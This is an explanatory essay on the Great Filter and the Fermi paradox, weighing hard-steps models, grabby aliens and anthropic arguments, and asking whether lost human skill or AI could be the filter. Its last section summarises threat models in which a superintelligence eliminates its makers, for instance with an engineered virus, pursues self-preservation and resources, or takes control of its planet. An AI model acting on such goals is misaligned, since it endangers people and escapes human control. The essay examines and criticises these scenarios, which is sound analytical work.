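# The Great Filter and the loss of human skill: could AI stop a civilisation from producing capable people?

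## What is the Great Filter, and what would count as one?

People learn much of skilled work by doing the easy parts first. A trainee accountant reconciles invoices, a junior programmer fixes small bugs, and after some years of this alongside someone who already knows the job, they can manage the hard parts too. The University of Bath's *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* describes how, if a machine does the easy parts better than a trainee would, senior staff may stop delegating, so that juniors never learn and nobody can replace the present experts. If this continued for a few generations in every trade that matters, society would be full of working machines that no living person could check, repair or rebuild.

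The science-fiction writer Habershaw (2026), in *The Great (AI) Filter*, likens such people to the Eloi of H. G. Wells's novel *The Time Machine*, frail descendants of humanity who have everything they need and no reason to strive for more. Habershaw also recalls a childhood joke about the holodeck, the room in *Star Trek* that produces whatever a visitor asks for. It would be the last thing humans ever invented, because nobody would come out. Perhaps, Habershaw suggests, this is why the universe looks empty, and other planets hold "gardens full of Eloi", idling among tools that earlier generations made and the present one could not copy. (Habershaw offers this as a question. The explanation Habershaw actually believes is that everyone is too far away to hear.)

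The Great Filter in Habershaw's title is the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes it extremely unlikely that dead matter becomes a lasting civilisation that expands visibly through space. Hanson inferred it from the absence of any sign of other civilisations. This absence is called the Great Silence, or the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at lunch in 1950 where everybody was. People who worry about machines' effect on human skill borrow Hanson's idea because the silence might be evidence about how societies like ours usually end up, and there is very little other evidence on that. Hanson's argument requires much more of a filter than popular use of the phrase suggests, and whether a loss of skill could be the filter depends on those requirements.

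### Why the silence needs explaining

Hanson (1998) begins *The Great Filter* with the claim that life will expand if it can. Organisms on Earth, including people, have spread into every niche they could reach. Hanson attributes this to selection. A few individuals can settle an empty place even when everyone else would rather stay at home, and their descendants then outnumber those of the individuals who stayed. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, rival peoples in Europe explored instead. It would make little difference if most of our descendants were content with virtual reality, since even the addicts would want more matter and energy for better computers. The claim does depend on the society staying internally competitive enough for members with minority views to act on them.

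Expansion would also be quick by astronomical standards. *Where Are They?* (Bostrom, 2008) describes hypothetical probes that land on a planet, mine it, build copies of themselves and launch them onward. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probes would reach every planet in our galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years across, within a couple of million years. At a hundredth, they would take about twenty million. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so a civilisation that started on one of them would have had plenty of time to spread across the galaxy.

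Hanson argues that we would notice a civilisation expanding through space, because settlers rearrange what they settle unless the most useful arrangement of matter happens to look exactly like untouched nature. A small amount of nuclear waste dropped into a star would visibly change its spectrum. Solar collectors built from a system's asteroids would change it more, and a bolder civilisation might dismantle whole stars. Yet Jupiter and the asteroid belt are intact, and astronomers can explain stars and galaxies well by natural processes alone. Hanson concludes that no civilisation whose effects have had time to reach us ever began such an expansion.

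Between a lifeless star system and an expansion of that kind Hanson lists nine steps, without claiming that the list is complete:

1. a suitable star system, with organic material in it
2. something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sex
6. many-celled life
7. animals with big brains that use tools
8. the stage humanity has reached now
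9. a colonisation explosion, in which life spreads outward at close to the speed of light

Specialists have a plausible account of nearly every step. Biologists can describe how molecules might have begun to copy themselves and how cells might have joined into bodies, and technological optimists can describe how a species with rockets gets to the stars. If all of these accounts were right, we should see signs of other civilisations in the sky. We see none, so at least one account is wrong, and at least one step is far harder than it looks. Finding a quite different route from dead matter to star-faring life would not help explain the absence, because the obstacles on our own route would then have to be larger still.

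Some explanations for why we see no alien civilisations need no filter, or only a smaller one. Travel between stars may be impossible even for machines, engineered stars may happen to look natural, or everything we can see may be a nature reserve. Hanson finds these less plausible than very unlikely steps in biology, but grants that there is ample room to disagree. *The great filter, branching histories, and unlikely events* (2012), a mathematical paper that defends the Great Filter theory against one objection, still describes it as "highly speculative".

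### Why easy evolution would be bad news

The silence limits the combined probability of all the steps, so evidence that one step is easy suggests that the rest, taken together, are harder. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) expresses this as a product. Let N be the number of planets in the observable universe that could support life, p the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation at our present level, and q the chance that such a civilisation goes on to become visible across the observable universe. The expected number of visible civilisations is N × p × q, and if a filter explains the silence, this product is not very large.

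If N is, say, 10²⁰ and p is around 10⁻²⁰, we are probably alone and q can have any value, even close to one. If p is instead one in a million, about 10¹⁴ civilisations have reached our stage, and q cannot be much above 10⁻¹⁴. A very small q would mean a large future filter, which is the part of the Great Filter (if any) that a civilisation at our stage has yet to pass.

Hanson therefore concludes that the easier the earlier steps were, the worse our prospects are. For this reason, Bostrom hopes that Mars is sterile. Life that arose there independently would show that the first steps are easy, and a fossil vertebrate would be much worse news than a microbe because it would show that more of the past steps are easy. Hanson extended the argument in 2021 in *Seeing ANYTHING Other Than Huge-Civ Is Bad News*. A journalist had suggested that alien probes in our skies would be a hopeful sign, since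 their makers would have survived long enough to send them. Hanson replied that the probes would also be a bad sign, because their makers would have got further than we have without becoming big and visible, so more of the filter would lie ahead of us. The only good news would be the discovery of a huge civilisation whose traces astronomers had misread.

None of this settles whether the filter is behind us or ahead of us. That dispute is largely about hard steps, which are evolutionary steps so unlikely that their expected time is longer than a planet has available.

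### How large the filter is

Hanson counts a billion trillion (10²¹) stars in our past universe, none of which has produced a visible expansion. Eleven steps would be enough to explain this if each let through, on a logarithmic average, one case in a hundred, since 100¹¹ is 10²². These eleven steps are counted differently from the nine lines of the list. They consist of about nine difficult biological transitions that Hanson infers mainly from the fossil record, the luck of starting on a suitable planet with a suitable sun, and one future step in which humanity either succeeds or soon destroys itself. For a transition that evolution could keep attempting, a factor of a hundred means an expected wait of about thirty billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

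If the difficulty is spread evenly, humanity's final step holds only one eleventh of the filter, measured in powers of ten, but it still leaves us a one per cent chance of getting through. Hanson (2010) similarly argues in *Beware future filters* that if even a tenth of the filter lies ahead, our chance of starting a wave of colonies is below one per cent. That post uses a count of 10²⁰ stars, so a tenth of the filter is two powers of ten, or a factor of a hundred.

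Hanson's 1998 essay used a figure of 10²¹ stars, while a later post of his, *Our Likely Future Filter*, used about 10²⁴ planets. The difference matters less than it seems, because a thousandfold increase is equivalent to one and a half more steps of the same difficulty.

### Three tests

A proposed future filter, such as nuclear war or the loss of human skill, has to explain why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations, so it must pass three tests. It must stop nearly every civilisation that meets it (reliability), those civilisations must never recover (permanence), and nothing they leave behind may expand visibly (silence).

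Hanson argues that an outcome can explain a substantial part of the filter only if it follows from situations like ours "with a very high reliability". The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman had supposed that civilisations never build galactic empires because they either destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or lose interest in aggression and territory. Hanson replies that if a substantial fraction of civilisations went that way, it would explain only a small part of the filter, and that proponents of such theories give no reason to expect higher reliability. Even a catastrophe that only one world in a million escapes would leave most of the filter unexplained, because it would account for only six of the filter's twenty-one powers of ten.

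Bostrom applies the same standard to natural disasters. Asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes don't meet it, because some civilisations would be lucky enough to escape them. A better candidate is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that ruins almost all of them. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) reports no known basis in physics or biology for a single lethal effect that works with near-100% efficiency, at the same stage, on virtually every habitable planet. A filter must also work reliably within each civilisation, because one dissenting group with a ship may be enough to get past it.

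*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a rule for estimating the risk of a complication that none of their patients has had. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. The same rule can be applied to civilisations, with expansion as the event. Suppose n civilisations reached our stage independently, each with the same chance q of expanding, and none did. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If n is 1,000, the chance of expanding is probably below 0.3%, and if n is a million, it is probably below 0.0003%.

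But nobody knows n. It may be one, counting only us, and our own outcome is still undecided. The formula then gives a limit of 300%, which rules nothing out, so we can infer nothing about our chances from the silence. Nor can we argue that n must be large because intelligence arose here. Bostrom calls this a fallacy, because every observer will find that intelligent life arose on their own planet, whether it is common or arises on one planet in a million billion. A confidence limit is also not the same as a probability, and using the word "probably" treats one as the other. Verendel and Häggström gave the filter argument a proper Bayesian treatment and found that the answer depended critically on the probabilities one starts from.

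To count as a Great Filter, a collapse must be permanent, which is a hard condition to meet. Hanson says a social collapse like Easter Island's would have to be far more severe, leaving nothing able to "try again". Rome and the Maya cities fell, but Bostrom calls a delay of a thousand years "a sneeze" on a cosmic timescale. Civilisations on older planets could have collapsed a thousand times and still have reached Earth hundreds of millions of years ago.

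Even if no humans survived a disaster, another species as advanced as humans might evolve. In another post, *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson estimates that Earth can support life for a further 1.5 billion years. That may be long enough for animals, big brains and something as advanced as humans to evolve again after a disaster that killed most multicellular organisms. Such a disaster would be "only a delay, not a filter". In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson allows just half a billion years for advanced life, and still judges that a full-scale nuclear war today would not be a filter. By this standard, even human extinction might not be one.

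Astronomers see no sign of anyone's handiwork, whether by living beings or machines, and the colonists in Hanson's 1998 essay include machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram. So a catastrophe does not explain this absence if it removes a civilisation's makers but leaves a successor that spreads to the stars. A successor is whatever carries on after the makers are gone or powerless, such as a population of machines. According to *How the 'Great Filter' could affect tech advances in space* (2014), Hanson has raised this difficulty for machine intelligence as a filter, because the robots would presumably go out and leave traces of their own.

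Hanson's Great Filter need not kill anyone, though. A civilisation that lives on in comfort but never leaves home also counts as filtered, because it is as silent as a dead one. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), which proposes depopulation as the filter ahead of us, defines the Great Filter more narrowly, as the filter that extinguishes life.

### Bottlenecks, setbacks and traps

People often use "filter" loosely to mean any grave danger to civilisation. In an article for ScienceAlert, the astronomer Michael Garrett wonders whether AI is a "formidable bottleneck" for civilisations and, a sentence or two later, whether it is the "great filter". The two terms should be kept separate, because a bottleneck may destroy many civilisations but some survive it and can expand. If a thousand civilisations met a bottleneck and one in ten survived, about a hundred would remain, and a single one could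 fill the galaxy.

We cannot always tell a bottleneck from a filter by looking at our own history. *Fermi and Lotka* gives reasons to doubt that the "Gaian bottleneck", a proposed early crisis in which most young planets lose whatever life they had, could be the Great Filter. One reason is that Earth got past it and is unlikely to be all that rare. But any planet with observers on it must have got past it, so Earth's survival is weak evidence that many other planets did too.

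A setback is a loss that someone later reverses. Even if it kills billions of people and lasts ten thousand years, it counts only as a delay when we try to explain why we see no signs of other civilisations.

A trap is a condition that a civilisation can survive in but cannot escape by its own efforts. Hanson's best guess about our own future filter is a trap: a stable and ever more entrenched world government that stops colonists from leaving because their descendants might one day return to contest Earth. Once innovation had run its course, such a government would need only to stay in control, not to be flexible or inventive. A trap amounts to a filter if nearly every civilisation falls into one and none gets out while its planet can still support advanced life. By Hanson's figure for Earth, the trap would have to hold for half a billion years, which is a very long time for a government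 to stay in control.

This is a demanding standard for lost skill, too. A society that forgot how its machines worked, went hungry, and relearned metallurgy over the next five thousand years would have suffered only a setback. Habershaw's Eloi are closer to being trapped. For that trap to be the filter, their descendants would have to keep failing to relearn for hundreds of millions of years, and the same would have to happen on nearly every planet where a civilisation got as far as ours. The machines that look after them would also have to never spread through space.

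## Is there reason to think the filter still lies ahead?

Anyone who calls nuclear war, AI or the loss of skill a Great Filter assumes that something still ahead of us has stopped nearly every other civilisation. That may be false, because if the origin of life were hard enough, the sky would look just as empty, and we could learn nothing from it about our future. So we need to know how hard the past steps were, but we have only one planet's history to go on.

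### Five locks and one hour

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of hard steps to the physicist Brandon Carter. In 1983, Carter noted that humans appeared about five billion years into the Sun's life of about ten billion. He saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer than a planet has, and that we are one of the rare cases where it happened in time. Observers exist only in those cases, and in most of them intelligence evolves late.

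Hanson explains the statistics with locks. Someone has one hour to open five combination locks in order, by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. All five locks open within the hour in only about one in ten thousand attempts. In those successful attempts, the average times are as follows:

| Lock | Expected time (hours) | Average time when all five open (hours) |
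|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 dials | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 dials | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 dials | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 dials | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The five-dial lock is ten times harder than the four-dial lock, yet each takes about fourteen minutes to open in the successful runs, because a lock that typically takes 100 hours is about as likely to open in one minute of the hour as in any other. Its difficulty affects how often a run succeeds, but barely affects when the lock opens in a successful run.

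Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) give the general rule in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. Suppose there are n hard steps in a window of length T, and the easy steps take a total of E. When all the steps are completed in the window, each hard step takes (T − E)/(n + 1) on average, and the time left at the end has the same average. The chance of success is proportional to Tⁿ. With three hard locks and 0.11 hours for the easy ones, the rule gives 0.22 hours, close to the figures in the table.

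In a 1998 essay, Hanson compared this pattern with the fossil record and estimated seven to nine hard steps, typically about 0.3 billion years apart. The 2021 paper uses two gaps, the roughly 0.4 billion years between Earth becoming habitable and life appearing, and the roughly 1.1 billion years left for complex life. If hard steps fill a window of 5.4 billion years, the early gap implies about twelve steps and the late gap about four. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle value, but the method is imprecise, since it gives both four and twelve for the same planet.

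The hard-steps model can't show how hard the steps were. Given that every step was completed in time for us to exist, a hard step would typically have taken about as long as one 10,000 times harder. For the same reason, the early appearance of life on Earth is poor evidence that life starts easily. The model is consistent with an enormous filter in our past, but we would need other evidence to show that there was one. Hanson places most of the filter in the evolution of life and intelligence because he thinks we understand those steps least.

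### Perhaps the steps were not hard

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which biologists usually take as a sign that it was unlikely.

Something can also look unique for other reasons. The first organisms to do it may occupy every place where a rival could have started, or they may destroy the conditions that made their own origin possible. For example, life probably began in air without oxygen and later added oxygen to it. Other origins may also have happened and left no trace. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago, separately from the ancestor of plants and algae. Biologists know of three species with these structures. If they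 had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have recognised this second origin.

This leaves Carter's question of why we arrived so late. Mills and colleagues answer that conditions on Earth did not allow us to appear earlier. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live anywhere long term, and the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after some 91% of Earth's history had passed. An open fire needs about 88% of today's oxygen level.

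They do not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model, and they acknowledge a gap in their alternative. The rise of oxygen might itself have been unlikely, or might require a planet with the right mass and composition from the start. In that case, much of the filter could still be behind us, in geology instead of biology.

Telescopes may eventually let us decide between the two views. If there were no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres and signs of technology should both be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Finding oxygen without technology would suggest that life and photosynthesis arise easily, but it would leave open whether the hard part was complex cells, animals or intelligence, or whether the filter lies ahead of us.

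Many people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little of the sky. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter – Is it just a matter of time?*, reply that we would readily have detected a colonisation explosion by now. That seems right for the kind of expansion Hanson describes, but the argument doesn't apply to civilisations that stay at home and use radio.

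### What uncertainty does to the puzzle

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the silence was never very surprising. People usually estimate the number of civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying single best guesses for a string of factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of planets with life. This makes the result look much more certain than the guesses are.

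"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine factors are multiplied together to get the chance of a civilisation arising at any one star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its midpoint, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and the chance of it being empty is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If a computer instead repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because several factors are sometimes small at once and make the product far smaller than one in a billion.

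Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with the real factors, in two ways. First, they drew at random from other researchers' published estimates. Second, they used their own judgement of the science, which left the chance of life beginning uncertain by at least 200 powers of ten. They also calculated how the second set of answers should change given that we have seen no other civilisations.

| | Alone in our galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
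|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | 30% | 10% |
| The authors' own judgement | 52% | 38% |
| The same, after seeing no one | 53–99.6% | 39–85% |

The last row is a range because the result depends on what counts as a search. Finding no signal from a thousand nearby stars hardly changes it. The fact that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy changes it a lot.

When a product of several factors turns out smaller than expected, we should lower our estimate most for the factor we knew least about. Here that factor is the origin of life. The median estimate of the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a detectable civilisation falls by at most half. The paper concludes that the silence should not make us more pessimistic about human survival.

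Sandberg and colleagues' conclusion depends on which steps they treated as highly uncertain. In their model, at least one in a hundred civilisations becomes detectable, and those that do stay detectable for at least a hundred years. The model therefore cannot include a future filter that only one civilisation in 10¹⁴ survives. They say the answer could change if the fraction that become detectable were radically uncertain, or if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven powers of ten. Still, it seems reasonable to treat the past steps as more uncertain, because chemists have grounds for thinking that the chance of life arising might be extremely small, and nobody has comparable grounds for thinking the same about a civilisation's chance of surviving.

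### Loud aliens that we can't see yet

Hanson and colleagues offer a different explanation for why we see no alien civilisations. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it takes, and lasts until another such civilisation displaces it.

Hanson and colleagues start from the apparent fact that we are early. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long. If there are six hard steps, a planet with more time has a vastly better chance of completing them, so most intelligent life should appear on long-lived planets in the distant future. We would be among the earliest 11% or so even if no planet stayed habitable for more than ten billion years, and among the earliest 1% if some stay habitable for more than a trillion. Hanson and colleagues' explanation is that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, setting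 a deadline after which nobody can evolve in an unoccupied region as we did.

We don't see grabby civilisations because they expand too fast. One that set out from 900 million light years away at nine-tenths of the speed of light would take a billion years to arrive, and would be visible from here only for the last hundred million. It would already have reached most of the places from which it could be seen. "If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

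In this model, the silence is compatible with a good deal of expansion, and the filter is smaller than Hanson's original one. Each grabby civilisation ends up with between 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁷ galaxies. At the paper's average of about 10⁸ stars per galaxy, that is roughly one expansion for every 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ stars. The filter in the 1998 essay was based on there being none among 10²¹ stars.

Part of that smaller filter could still lie ahead. Grabby civilisations presumably grow out of quiet ones like ours. If one in three quiet civilisations became grabby, quiet ones would be almost as rare as grabby ones, and we would have no neighbours. We should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if the chance of a quiet one becoming grabby is below about one in ten thousand. We should expect one to exist there now only if that chance is below one in ten million, assuming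 each civilisation lasts a million years. An optimist about our future should therefore expect to find nobody else in the galaxy. A radio signal from a nearby star would be alarming because it would suggest that civilisations like ours very rarely become grabby.

All of this depends on the hard steps that Mills and colleagues dispute, because without them we may not be early. It also assumes that expansion would be visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space quietly, so we can't safely infer from a natural-looking sky that no one is expanding. If expansion is usually quiet, there may be no filter. The paper recommends searching for weak traces and for artefacts, which researchers have barely begun to do.

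### Counting observers

The most direct argument for a future filter comes from our own existence. It uses the self-indication assumption, under which you should favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates two people if it lands heads, but only one if it lands tails. If you know this and know that you are one of the people created, then by the self-indication assumption, heads is twice as likely as tails.

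Katja Grace, who wrote a thesis on the subject in 2010, applied the rule to the Great Filter using three imaginary worlds. Each world has three planets and three stages of life, and we are at the middle stage. Only one planet in each world reaches the last stage, and the worlds differ only in where the other two stop.

| Position of the filter | Planets at stage 1 | Planets at stage 2 (ours) | Planets at stage 3 | Probability before | Probability after |
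|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before stage 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Between stages 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Between stages 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

Grace first weights each of the three possible worlds by its whole population, which gives odds of 3 to 5 to 7. But we know that we are at the middle stage, so only the planets at that stage count, and the odds become 1 to 1 to 3. The filter is ahead of us in the third world, so the probability that it is still to come rises from a third to three fifths. With billions of planets instead of three, that probability would be close to 1.

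The main objection to the self-indication assumption is that it also leads to conclusions most people find absurd. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* (Xu, 2021) describes a case in which physicists find two theories equally plausible, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Someone who follows the assumption should be practically certain of the theory with more observers before anyone does an experiment. If an experiment then favoured the other theory by a million to one, this person would still favour the theory with more observers by a million to one. Grace's result comes from the same step of multiplying a theory's probability by the number of observers it implies. Some defenders accept the conclusion in Xu's case because they think the alternatives are worse.

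In *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters*, Grace replies that we need not settle the matter, because the main rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, also tends to imply a larger future filter. This rule favours worlds in which observers like you make up a larger share of some wider group. If the group includes everyone at all three stages, our stage has a third of the observers in the first world, a fifth in the second and three sevenths in the third, and the probability of a future filter rises from 33% to about 45%. If the group includes only observers at our own stage, the share is 100% in every world and the probability stays at 33%. The rule doesn't specify which group to use, so this is weak support for a larger future filter.

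Grace's three worlds also do not account for time. The self-indication assumption favours any world with many civilisations at our stage, including worlds where they all appeared recently and none has had time to spread. The grabby model describes similar worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* combined that model with the self-indication assumption and concluded with high confidence that the future will contain many grabby civilisations, which would typically become visible from Earth in about 1.5 billion years. With the self-sampling assumption, it found more support for our being alone. Neither result requires nearly all civilisations at our stage to fail.

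Xu, whose post draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, adds that a civilisation that expanded could simulate enormous numbers of people at our stage. Those people count as observers too, so the same rule would favour worlds where some civilisations get past the filter. I would put little weight on an argument whose conclusion depends this much on which observers we count.

### Life next door

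Evidence about the past steps would be more useful than any of these rules, which is why Bostrom cares so much whether Mars is sterile. If life had started independently twice in one solar system, Bostrom argues, it must have started millions of times across the galaxy. Even if Mars had microbes, the filter could still be a later step in our past, such as the evolution of complex cells from simple ones, which took some 1.8 billion years and apparently happened only once.

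Finding life on Mars would be worrying mainly if it had begun independently of life on Earth. Rocks travel between planets, and Hanson points out that if life began on one planet and spread to the other, we would know little more than before. A Martian microbe with our genetic code would therefore be much less worrying than one with a different chemistry.

The evidence so far falls well short of either. Hanson's essay discussed a 1996 report of single-cell life on early Mars, and Wilman and colleagues still describe the evidence for Martian life as contested. In September 2025 NASA announced that its Perseverance rover had found mineral spots in a Martian mudstone that microbes can produce on Earth, although chemistry without life might produce them too. In April 2025 astronomers led by Nikku Madhusudhan reported a possible trace of dimethyl sulfide, a gas that comes mainly from living things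 on Earth, in the atmosphere of the distant planet K2-18b. Other teams reanalysed the data and found the signal too weak to support the claim.

Wilman and colleagues write that if the filter lies ahead, astronomers should find many planets with signs of life and few or none with signs of technology. The closer the filter is to our present stage, the stronger the contrast should be. But a hard step between simple life and intelligence would produce the same pattern. Our telescopes would also struggle to detect a civilisation like ours around another star, so astronomers could see this pattern even if technology were fairly common.

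### How much weight a future filter can bear

A rough calculation shows how much an empty sky should raise the probability of a future filter. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, someone gives a 50% chance that the past steps are hard enough to explain an empty universe, a 45% chance that the past and future steps are both easy, and a 5% chance that an easy past is followed by an enormous future filter. An empty sky rules out the second possibility. The other two keep their ten-to-one odds, so the probability of the enormous future filter rises from 5% to about 9%.

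Now suppose that biologists find complex life on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth, and that this makes a hard past ten times less credible relative to an easy one. The odds become even, so the probability of a future filter is 50%. The starting figures are invented, and a filter divided between past and future would complicate the calculation. Even so, the silence becomes a strong warning only when we have separate reasons to think that the past was easy. At present we have arguments that it might have been, but no second example of life.

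Even the 9% would be split among nuclear war, AI, an entrenched world government, the loss of skill and causes that nobody has thought of. We can't tell from the empty sky how to divide it. For that we need evidence about the dangers themselves, and about whether any of them could stop nearly every civilisation for good.

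## Could advanced AI be the filter by destroying its makers?

Bostrom describes a promising future filter as a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that ruins almost all of them. AI fits this description better than most dangers do, because a species that builds computers has reasons to keep improving them, whatever its biology. Garrett (2024) argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, usually arrives before a species has settled more than one planet. Technical civilisations would then typically last less than 200 years.

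### A race between computers and rockets

Garrett assumes that other civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that all of them develop AI early in their technical history. The danger then comes in two stages. While AI is still a tool, rival groups turn it into weapons, and it makes decisions so quickly that a conflict can escalate far beyond what anyone intended and end in nuclear war. Once AI becomes superintelligent, it no longer needs its makers. They take up energy and space that it could use for computing, so it might treat them as a nuisance and get rid of them, for example by releasing an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that people could save themselves by merging with machines, since bodies need a lot of upkeep and would give the AI little in return.

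A civilisation spread over several planets would be safer. If AI ruined one planet, people on the others could learn from the disaster, and an isolated outpost would be a good place to test dangerous systems. But AI can improve with few physical constraints, whereas space travel is limited by energy, materials and the harsh environment of space. Garrett thinks superintelligence could be a few decades away and a self-sustaining settlement on another planet many decades or even centuries away, and he expects superintelligence to come first in every civilisation.

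That order may not hold everywhere. A species on a small planet with weak gravity and a habitable neighbour might settle the neighbour before it built a good computer. A second planet would be a better defence against nuclear war than against a superintelligence, which could follow the settlers. Garrett's paper describes machines as especially well adapted to space.

### What a short lifetime does to the Drake equation

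Garrett puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate how many civilisations in our galaxy are transmitting radio signals at any one time:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

| Part of the equation | Meaning | Garrett's value |
|---|---|---|
| R* × fp × ne | Planets suitable for life that form in the galaxy each year | about 0.1 |
| fl × fi × ft | Fraction of those planets that develop life, then intelligence, then advanced technology | about 0.1 |
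| L | Years for which a civilisation transmits | 100–200 |
| N | Civilisations transmitting now | 1–2 |

The first two rows multiply to 0.01, so N is about 0.01 × L, and a lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives one or two civilisations in the galaxy, including ours. Radio astronomers would have very little chance of finding any other, because the most sensitive telescopes see only a small patch of sky at a time, and stray signals like ours are hard to pick up even from nearby stars. Garrett concludes that such short lifetimes are consistent with the searches having found nothing.

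Long lifetimes are consistent with it too. Astronomers often use the optimistic value of 0.1 in the second row, but Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many powers of ten smaller. If the true value were one in a million, only about one civilisation would be transmitting at a time, even if each lasted ten million years.

The absence of colonists is a bigger difficulty. The Drake equation counts the civilisations that are transmitting now, but any civilisation that ever existed could have sent out probes. Garrett's figures imply one new civilisation in our galaxy every century. If that rate had held for even half of the galaxy's ten billion years, fifty million civilisations would have arisen, and not one would have started an expansion that we can see. By the surgeons' rule of 3/n, the chance of a civilisation starting one would have to be below about one in seventeen million. Garrett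 gives reasons to expect that AI would ruin many civilisations, perhaps most, but none of those reasons supports a chance that low.

L is also an average, so a few survivors raise it a lot. If one civilisation in ten million lasted a billion years, it would add a hundred years to the average.

Garrett wants governments to regulate AI quickly, and he wants humans to settle other planets sooner. This is sensible if AI is dangerous, but it's hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is the Great Filter. If regulation or settlement worked even one time in a million, about fifty of those fifty million civilisations would have survived, and any of them could have filled the galaxy.

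### A second intelligent species

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, an essay for people who work in US intelligence, settles on AI as a candidate by ruling out other threats. Natural disasters are, in Bailey's view, too rare, since one estimate puts the chance of human extinction from all natural causes below 1 in 14,000 a year. Climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond. Nuclear weapons need scarce expertise, and their owners are afraid to use them. Bailey thinks a filter would have to strike too fast for anyone to adapt, and that AI might do so because people do not fully understand it and are installing it everywhere.

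Bailey then compares AI with a second intelligent species. Humans last shared the planet with one when the Neanderthals were alive, and the Neanderthals disappeared. An AI could be dangerous without hating people. Bailey draws on Bostrom's ideas that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, and that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. People and machines would then compete for the same resources.

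The elimination is weaker than the comparison. Bailey sets aside the possibility that life rarely begins, arguing that we should assume Earth is an average planet. Bostrom calls this kind of inference from our own existence a fallacy, so Earth's example can't rule out a filter in our past.

*Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a discussion paper by the economist Wim Naudé for the IZA Institute of Labor Economics, is mainly about the danger from AI that aliens have built. In one passage, Naudé suggests that superintelligence may be a technology that every civilisation eventually discovers and that destroys all of them. The rest of the paper instead describes a superintelligence that improves itself, takes control of its planet and, perhaps millions of years later, colonises the galaxy, which Naudé thinks may be inevitable. Naudé recommends developing AI faster, so that we have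 some protection against alien AI, while Bailey suggests considering a global moratorium on some AI research.

### Where are the machines?

An AI that killed everyone on its home planet and carried on without them would be their successor. It could travel between stars more easily than its makers could, since it would need no air or food. Bostrom estimates that fast probes could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years, so an AI that replaced its makers three billion years ago would have had time to do this more than a thousand times. If such takeovers were common, we should either see the results or not be here.

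Gregory Lewis makes this objection in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). He argues that hostile AI cannot be what has stopped most civilisations like ours, because we do not observe any hostile AI and none has wiped us out.

The objection applies to friendly AI as well. *The great filter is early or AI is hard*, a very short blog post, assumes that an AI, once built, could easily colonise the universe. The filter must therefore stop civilisations before they can build one. If AI is easy to build, we could conceivably have built it already or be about to, so the filter must be behind us. The only alternative is that AI is hard to build. Every year of progress in AI makes that less plausible, unless an AI that can colonise a galaxy is much harder to build than the kinds we have.

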